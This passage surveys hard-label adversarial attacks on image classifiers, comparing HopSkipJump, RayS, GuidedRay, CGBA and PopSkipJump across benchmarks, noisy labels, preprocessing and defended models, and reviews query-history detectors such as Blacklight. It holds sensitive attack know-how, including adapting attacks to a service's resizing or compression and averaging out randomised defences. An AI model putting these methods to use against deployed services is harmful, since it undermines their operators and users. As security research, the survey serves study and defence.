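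Yuan and colleagues, who developed GuidedRay, compared six attacks on a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 for ImageNet, using 1,000 images per dataset. In targeted tests, they gave every attack except RayS the same image of the target class. Each cell shows the success rates after 1,000 and 5,000 queries, in that order, and the headings give the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Bounce is a geometric attack from 2024.

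| Attack | CIFAR-10 untargeted, 0.01 | ImageNet untargeted, 0.03 | CIFAR-10 targeted, 0.03 | ImageNet targeted, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 2%, 6% | 5%, 8% | 1%, 8% | 2%, 6% |
| HopSkipJump | 16%, 40% | 13%, 19% | 9%, 52% | 18%, 36% |
| Tangent Attack | 15%, 40% | 12%, 18% | 9%, 51% | 17%, 33% |
| Bounce | 19%, 46% | 13%, 20% | 11%, 70% | 16%, 29% |
| RayS | 23%, 54% | 68%, 93% | 14%, 39% | 0%, 0% |
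| GuidedRay | 29%, 57% | 68%, 94% | 31%, 81% | 25%, 40% |

The sign-flipping attacks have their greatest advantage in untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where RayS succeeded on 48% of the images with 500 queries and HopSkipJump succeeded on 19% with 5,000. RayS failed completely in targeted attacks on ImageNet because it starts by raising every pixel value equally, which rarely produces the target class out of 1,000.

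The 0.2 limit in the last column allows a change of 51 levels, which is easy to see, but GuidedRay still failed on 60% of the images. With 30 photographs of the target class instead of one, it succeeded on 77% after 5,000 queries.

In the targeted CIFAR-10 test, HopSkipJump got within 0.03 on 52% of the images after 5,000 queries, which is consistent with the median of 0.028 that Chen and colleagues reported. On ImageNet it got within 0.03 on only 19% of the images here, whereas Chen and colleagues' untargeted median of 0.017 after 5,000 queries means that more than half of their images were within that distance, and Rahmati and colleagues' median of 0.031 implies close to half. The DenseNet may be harder to attack than a ResNet-50, but a difference of this size again suggests different code or settings. Against the better version of HopSkipJump, RayS's lead would be smaller but would probably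 remain, since even a 70% success rate at 5,000 queries would only match what RayS achieved with about 1,000.

### Vision transformers and adversarially trained networks

For L2 attacks on newer networks, the 2026 paper by Khine and colleagues has the widest set of results. They compared HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT, CGBA and CGBA-H with their LGC and LGC-H, a variant that follows CGBA-H's search path. The table names the untargeted attack with the smallest median perturbation at each query budget. The results for the four standard networks use 200 ImageNet images per network. ViT stands for vision transformer.

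| Network | 1,000 queries | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | LGC, 4.5 | LGC, 2.5 | LGC, 2.0 | LGC, 1.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | LGC, 6.0 | LGC, 3.0 | LGC, 2.2 | LGC, 1.8 |
| VGG-16 | LGC-H, 5.1 | LGC-H, 2.8 | LGC-H, 2.1 | CGBA, 1.4 |
| ViT | LGC, 8.9 | CGBA-H, 4.1 | CGBA, 2.2 | CGBA, 1.4 |
| ViT, adversarially trained | LGC, 2.6 | LGC, 2.1 | CGBA, 1.8 | CGBA, 1.3 |

In targeted attacks, LGC had the smallest median perturbation in every case except the ResNet-50 at 1,000 queries, where HopSkipJump reached 60.6 and LGC 64.2. LGC also led on two networks trained to classify scenes from the Places365 dataset, with medians of 2.0 and 1.8 in untargeted attacks after 10,000 queries.

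LGC's lead on the ResNet-50 depends on an unusually poor result for CGBA, whose median perturbation was 5.3 after 10,000 queries in this test but 1.44 after 5,000 in its own paper. If the older figure is right, CGBA needs about half as many queries as LGC to reach a similar perturbation size. CGBA's lead on the vision transformers is more convincing because the developers of a rival attack ran the test. Duwe and colleagues' 2026 comparison also found CGBA-H weak on ResNets and strong on a ViT.

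An attacker without the autoencoder that LGC needs does best with CGBA or CGBA-H on both transformers at every budget in the table. In the untargeted tests on the standard ViT, their perturbations were already less than 15% larger than LGC's after 1,000 queries.

Surprisingly, after 1,000 untargeted queries, all six attacks had smaller median perturbations on the adversarially trained ViT than on the standard ViT. The medians were 18.0 versus 24.3 for HopSkipJump, 4.2 versus 10.1 for CGBA and 2.6 versus 8.9 for LGC. Adversarial training often makes a network less confident, so a small smooth change may be enough to overturn many of its correct answers. After 10,000 queries, only HopSkipJump, Sign-OPT and, narrowly, CGBA-H had larger medians on the adversarially trained ViT.

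The means make this network look more robust than the medians do, because some of its images were very hard to attack. They also change the ranking of the attacks. After 10,000 queries, CGBA had the smallest median but only the fourth-smallest mean, 3.4, while CGBA-H had the smallest mean, 2.8. The median or an even lower percentile matters to an attacker who can choose among many images, while the mean or the worst cases matter to someone who needs to change the label of every image.

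Adversarial training gave much better protection in the targeted L-infinity tests by Yuan and colleagues. They attacked two adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a perturbation limit of 0.03, just under the usual 8/255. After 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of the images on both networks, and no other attack exceeded 1.3%. On the standard network, GuidedRay succeeded on 81%. Extra queries hardly helped the older attacks. Between 500 and 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump's success rate on one of the adversarially trained networks rose only from 0.9% to 1.2%.

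TtBA and ARS-OPT are hard to place in the same ranking because Khine and colleagues tested neither, and ARS-OPT's best results relied on surrogate networks. On current evidence, LGC is the fastest L2 attack in its first 1,000 queries, and CGBA is the best on transformers at larger budgets. For the L-infinity norm, RayS and GuidedRay perform best in untargeted attacks, and GuidedRay performs best in targeted ones.

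### The gap to white-box attacks

Chen and colleagues compare the distances HopSkipJump reaches with the average distances for two targeted white-box attacks. Carlini and Wagner's method minimises the L2 size of the perturbation. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes repeated small steps along the sign of the gradient to keep the L-infinity size small. All distances are measured with pixel values from 0 to 1.

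| Dataset and norm | White-box mean | HopSkipJump median, 5,000 queries | HopSkipJump median, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.014 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.96 | 38.79 | 10.95 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 0.01 | 0.219 | 0.091 |

On CIFAR-10, the gap between HopSkipJump and white-box attacks has essentially closed by 20,000 queries. HopSkipJump's figures there are smaller, but they are medians and the white-box figures are means, which are usually higher. The white-box results also seem to come from earlier papers that used other networks, so the comparison doesn't show that HopSkipJump beats an attacker with full access. On ImageNet, targeted HopSkipJump's perturbations are still about 11 times as large as the white-box ones in L2 and 9 times as large in L-infinity. The best later result, CGBA-H's median of 4.03 on a ResNet-50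 after 20,000 queries, reduces the L2 gap to a factor of about four.

Chen and colleagues also write that untargeted HopSkipJump matches these white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. The comparison favors HopSkipJump because the white-box attacks were targeted, and producing a particular wrong label takes a larger change than producing any wrong label.

The GeoDA paper's white-box figures cannot measure the gap, because they are probably on a different scale from its other rows, such as one that divides by the size of the image. The paper lists L2 medians of 0.026 for DeepFool and 0.034 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, about 39 and 30 times smaller than GeoDA's best, which would be a much wider gap. On the scale of the other rows, 0.026 would mean a root-mean-square change of less than a fiftieth of a level per pixel value, which is unlikely.

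## Noisy labels, coarse inputs and defended models

The attacks described so far assume that a classifier always gives the same image the same label and receives each probe exactly as the attacker made it. Both assumptions can fail, because some defences add randomness and most services resize, round or compress an image before classifying it.

### How one wrong answer misleads a binary search

Suppose that the line from x to the adversarial image x̃ crosses the boundary 70% of the way along. A binary search first queries the midpoint, where the model should return the original label. If it wrongly returns an adversarial label, the attacker continues in the half nearer x, which does not contain the boundary. Even if the later answers are all correct, each one is the original label, so the search ends at the midpoint. The attacker treats the midpoint as a boundary point, but it is not adversarial,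 and HopSkipJump's tiny probes around it never reach the boundary.

A search on a 224 by 224 colour image usually takes 26 queries. If 5% of answers are wrong, there is a 74% chance that the search contains at least one error. Errors near the end do less harm because the remaining interval is short. Sending each query three times and taking the majority answer lowers this chance to 17%, but triples the number of queries.

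Estimating the normal is much less fragile, because each wrong answer only flips the sign of one probe in the average. If a share ε of the answers is wrong, the average's component along the normal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ε. The attacker can compensate by using 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many probes, or 1.23 times for 5% errors and 1.56 times for 10%.

### PopSkipJump's search and probe count

PopSkipJump, by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, replaces the binary search with a search that never rules out part of the line because of a single answer. It assumes that the probability of the original label follows an S-shaped curve along the line from x̃ to x. The curve's three unknowns are the position of the boundary, how gradually the probability changes there, and a base rate of wrong answers that is the same along the whole line.

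The attacker starts with all combinations of these unknowns equally likely and queries the point where the answer should be most informative. Each answer updates the probabilities, so later answers can correct the effect of a wrong one. Every ten queries or so, the attacker recalculates how many probes the next estimate of the normal will need. The search stops when ten more queries would save no more than ten probes.

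To set the number of probes, the attacker first calculates the alignment a that HopSkipJump's usual 100√t probes would give without noise. The number needed for the same alignment is

N ≈ a²(d − 1) / ((1 − a²)κ²),

where κ is the average component along the normal of a probe multiplied by its answer, for Gaussian probes of variance 1. Without noise, κ is about 0.80 and N is HopSkipJump's usual number. With 5% of answers wrong, κ falls to 0.72.

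The exact number of probes may matter little. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used up to five times HopSkipJump's usual number on noise-free classifiers, and the distance reached with a given total of queries hardly changed.

### What noise costs the attacker

In the simplest test, the MNIST digit classifier replaced a fixed share of its labels with other labels chosen at random. The table shows median distances as multiples of HopSkipJump's noise-free result, with the median number of queries in brackets. Ratios are safer than raw distances because the paper has two tables whose values for the same distances differ by a factor of about 100.

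| Labels replaced | PopSkipJump | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, majority of three | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.98 (14,270) | 1 (12,844) | 0.97 (38,532) | 0.75 (27,560) |
| 5% | 1.03 (17,856) | 3.5 (13,333) | 1.2 (42,009) | 26 (27,561) |
| 10% | 1.07 (17,931) | 6.0 (13,108) | 2.2 (40,813) | 26 (27,551) |

PopSkipJump needed only about a quarter more queries to handle the noise. Taking the majority of three answers helped HopSkipJump but not the Boundary Attack, which still ended about 26 times as far away.

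Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested four kinds of noise that depend on the image, using 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10:

- choosing the label at random according to the model's probabilities
- switching off random parts of the network, known as dropout
- adding Gaussian noise to the input
- cropping and resizing the input at random.

After 32 iterations, PopSkipJump's distances were almost the same for every type and level of noise, and close to HopSkipJump's on the noise-free network. The paper concludes that randomised defences offer almost no extra robustness to such attacks.

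That conclusion applies to distance, not to the number of queries. At high noise levels, one attack could take a million queries, and the paper acknowledges that PopSkipJump can need orders of magnitude more queries than it does without noise. A service that limits queries could therefore still benefit from randomness. The reported distances are also slightly shorter than a real attacker would need, because they are measured to the point where the original and adversarial labels are equally likely. The researchers located that point with the model's true probabilities, and a real attacker would have to go somewhat farther to get the wrong label reliably.

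Repeating HopSkipJump's queries until it matched PopSkipJump took several orders of magnitude more queries, even at low noise. The main reason was HopSkipJump's short probes. A calculation for Gaussian input noise, which is not in the paper, shows the size of the effect. Assume a flat boundary through b, and let k be the typical distance a probe moves b along the normal, divided by the typical distance the noise moves it. The noise then multiplies the number of probes needed by

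1 + 1/k².

For a CIFAR-10 image with D = 0.5 and noise of one pixel level (1/255), HopSkipJump's usual probes would need about 1.8 million times as many repetitions as without noise, while PopSkipJump's longer probes would need only 1.6 times as many.

### Probes smaller than one pixel level

Rounding is a problem for short probes even when labels are not random. For D = 10 and a 224 by 224 colour image, HopSkipJump's probe radius of D/d changes each pixel value by about 0.0000002. The levels of an 8-bit image are 0.004 apart, which is about 23,000 times larger. The following calculation, which is not from the papers, shows that the consequences depend on how the attacker stores b.

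If b is an 8-bit image, every probe rounds back to b. The service returns the same label each time, so the attacker learns nothing about the normal.

If the attacker keeps fractional pixel values and the service rounds them, a few values in b will be close enough to a rounding threshold for a probe to push them across. Assuming the values are spread evenly between levels, each probe pushes about five across, and 1,000 probes push about 40 different values across. The answers can depend only on those 40 of the normal's 150,528 entries. If the entries are of similar size, the answers can support an alignment of at most about 0.017, compared with 0.065 without rounding.

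Rounding in effect turns a smooth boundary into a staircase, so very short probes measure the direction of one step instead of the overall slope. Probes that raise or lower every value by a full level would avoid this, but their L2 length is 1.5, which is reasonable at D = 10 but longer than D near the end of a successful attack.

### Measured effects of resizing, rounding and compression

Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, measured how such processing affects hard-label attacks. They attacked a ResNet-18 on 1,000 ImageNet images with 5,000 queries each and tuned every attack's settings. The table gives HopSkipJump's mean L2 distances, measured on the original image before processing. The adapted versions take the processing into account.

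| Processing before the classifier | Untargeted, standard | Untargeted, adapted | Targeted, standard | Targeted, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | 32.2 | – |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 | 38.2 | 32.9 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, nearest pixel | 16.5 | 3.7 | 153.4 | 33.3 |
| Resize from 1,024 to 224, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 | 188.4 | 50.3 |
| Round to 4 bits | 9.7 | 3.1 | 63.7 | 39.3 |
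| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 | 63.2 | 25.1 |

The largest increase is about sevenfold, but much of the effect of resizing comes from the larger image. Nearest-pixel resizing keeps only about one pixel in 21. The distance h to the boundary stays the same, but the attacker's random probes now cover 21 times as many values. By the alignment formula, this reduces the alignment by a factor of √21, or about 4.6, when there are few probes, and the untargeted distance grew by the same factor. The root-mean-square change per pixel value was therefore about 2.4 levels, the same as without resizing, so the larger L2 distance does not mean a more visible change.

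Bilinear resizing averages four neighbouring pixels, which also weakens random noise by about a third. This effect and the larger image together give a predicted factor of 6.9, close to the measured 7.1.

Rounding inputs to 4 bits, which leaves only 16 levels, made tuned HopSkipJump less efficient but didn't stop it. It still found adversarial images at less than three times its usual distance. With JPEG, the adapted attack did better than with no processing, in both untargeted and targeted attacks. With 4-bit rounding, it did slightly better in untargeted attacks but worse in targeted ones. One likely reason for the gains is that rounding can magnify a tiny change by moving a value just below a threshold up a whole level.

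*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) proposed cropping, rescaling, reducing the number of bits and JPEG compression as defences. The newer results suggest that these mostly work against attackers who don't know about them. But Sitawarin and colleagues needed only about 50 queries to identify a common resizing method on publicly hosted models, and about 630 to identify an arbitrary one. More queries did not make up for ignoring the processing. A standard version of QEBA stopped improving after about 10,000 queries and never reached distances as small as the adapted version's.

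Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz had already adapted HopSkipJump to image resizing in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021). Their method draws noise at the classifier's resolution and maps it back to the larger image. In Sitawarin and colleagues' tests with nearest-pixel resizing, it scored 3.9 in untargeted attacks and 112.6 in targeted ones, where lower is better.

Gao and colleagues also studied filters designed to protect the resizing step. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood. This slows HopSkipJump because once a change to a single pixel is large enough, increasing it has no further effect. For example, if the values are 1, 2 and 3, raising the 2 can lift the median to 3 but no higher. After adapting the attack, they found weaknesses in four of the five defences they tested, including the median filter. The exception was a filter that picks neighbouring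 pixels at random.

### HopSkipJump against defended MNIST models

Brendel and colleagues argued early on that label-only attacks withstand simple defences better than attacks that use gradients or scores. Chen and colleagues tested HopSkipJump against four kinds of defended model, all trained on MNIST:

| Model | Largest change allowed | Queries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | L-infinity 0.3 | 1,000 | 86% |
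| Defensive distillation | L-infinity 0.3 | 50,000 | 99% |
| Region-based classification | L-infinity 0.3 | 2,000 | 82% |
| Region-based classification | L2 3.0 | 2,000 | 93% |
| Adversarial training | L-infinity 0.3 | 50,000 | 11.0% |
| Random forest, pixels rounded at 0.1 | L2 3.0 | 1,000 | 96% |
| Random forest, pixels rounded at 0.5 | L2 3.0 | 25,000 | 99% |

Distillation did little to stop HopSkipJump. It hides the gradient, but a label depends only on which class scores highest, so distillation can leave the decision boundary unchanged.

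Region-based classification labels random points around the image and takes a majority vote. The result is still somewhat random near the boundary, which made HopSkipJump unstable until Chen and colleagues loosened the binary search's tolerance to 0.01. Under their formula for L2 attacks, this tolerance gives a probe radius of 0.28D on MNIST, the same radius PopSkipJump later used. With 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump performed about as well as a white-box attack tailored to this defence.

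The random forest, a collection of decision trees, has no gradient. The classifier first set each pixel to 1 if it exceeded a threshold and to 0 otherwise. With the threshold at 0.1, the high success rate is weak evidence of the attack's strength, because an L2 change of 3 is enough to switch on all 784 pixels. A threshold of 0.5 is a better test, since the same change can switch on only about 36 black pixels. HopSkipJump still reached a median distance of 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack was at 5 after 25,000.

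HopSkipJump's success on this staircase-like boundary fits the calculation for rounded images. Binary search stops where one pixel is about to switch, and the probes can identify that pixel. There are only 784 pixels, each of which can change the label, so an attack can still progress by getting information about a few pixels at a time. It would progress far more slowly on a large photograph with 256 levels per value.

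Adversarial training protects a model differently, by pushing the boundary away from the training images. If no adversarial image exists within the allowed distance, an attacker cannot find one using either labels or gradients. The white-box basic iterative method succeeded on only 7.4% of the images, fewer than HopSkipJump did, so the defence did not depend on hiding information. HopSkipJump's higher success rate also shows that the white-box attack missed some adversarial images.

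### Random or withheld answers near the boundary

All of these attacks need informative answers close to the boundary, so a defender can try to make only those answers unreliable by adding a little noise to each input. In the running example, the original image x is at distance 1 from the boundary, and noise of one pixel level typically moves an image only 0.004 along the normal. The label of x therefore stays the same, while an image at the boundary gets each label about half the time.

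Sitawarin and colleagues cite two studies, from 2021 and 2022, which found that small random noise hindered all the hard-label attacks they tested. PopSkipJump shows that an attacker can average out the noise with more queries, and longer probes reduce the number required. Noise is therefore most useful with a strict query limit, and when the attacker is already close to x and cannot lengthen the probes much. It can also change the labels of ordinary images near a boundary.

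Another defense, which Chen and colleagues suggest but did not test, is to return "unknown" when the classifier's confidence is low. If "unknown" does not count as a success, the attacker has to cross the whole low-confidence zone, so the smallest successful change becomes larger. But the far edge of that zone is also a boundary between two outputs, and HopSkipJump could probably estimate its direction in the same way. Honest users would also get "unknown" for unclear images.

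### Detecting near-duplicate queries

A service can also look for the attack in its query records. Hard-label attacks submit hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* proposed keeping a history of queries and using a trained network to measure how similar each new query is to the earlier ones.

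*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) made the comparison much faster with a system of the same name. The system computes a small set of hashes, which are short codes derived from parts of the image. Small changes to an image leave most of these codes unchanged, so Blacklight flags a query if enough of its codes match those of an earlier one. The average lookup time does not grow with the number of stored queries.

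In tests with five attacks on datasets from MNIST to ImageNet, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within two to six queries, although detecting the Boundary Attack took up to about 40 on average. For HopSkipJump and the other three attacks, it flagged more than 90% of queries, compared with less than 2% for the earlier detector. When the service rejected every flagged query, no attack succeeded, whereas 78% to 100% succeeded against the earlier detector.

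Blacklight does not make the classifier more robust or protect it against adversarial images that an attacker develops on a substitute model. The service also has to store data about its users' queries. Li, Shan and colleagues assume that the service clears this data every day or two, and keeping it longer would require more storage.

False alarms are another problem, because some honest users also send similar images. A fixed security camera, for example, produces long runs of nearly identical frames. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) therefore adds a second check. After finding a group of similar queries, the detector examines how the classifier's probabilities change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses new queries based on earlier outputs, so these probabilities should be related over time. The researchers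 expect no such relation between ordinary camera frames, which seems optimistic, since gradual changes in light or movement could also produce a pattern.

Lee and colleagues report detecting all the attacks, including HopSkipJump, with a false positive rate of at most 6%, compared with 97% and 42% for other leading detectors. Even 6% is high for a service whose users are nearly all honest. If one in 1,000 checked cases were an attack, a 6% rate would produce about 60 false alarms for each real attack. Adaptive attackers have also weakened Blacklight and similar detectors.
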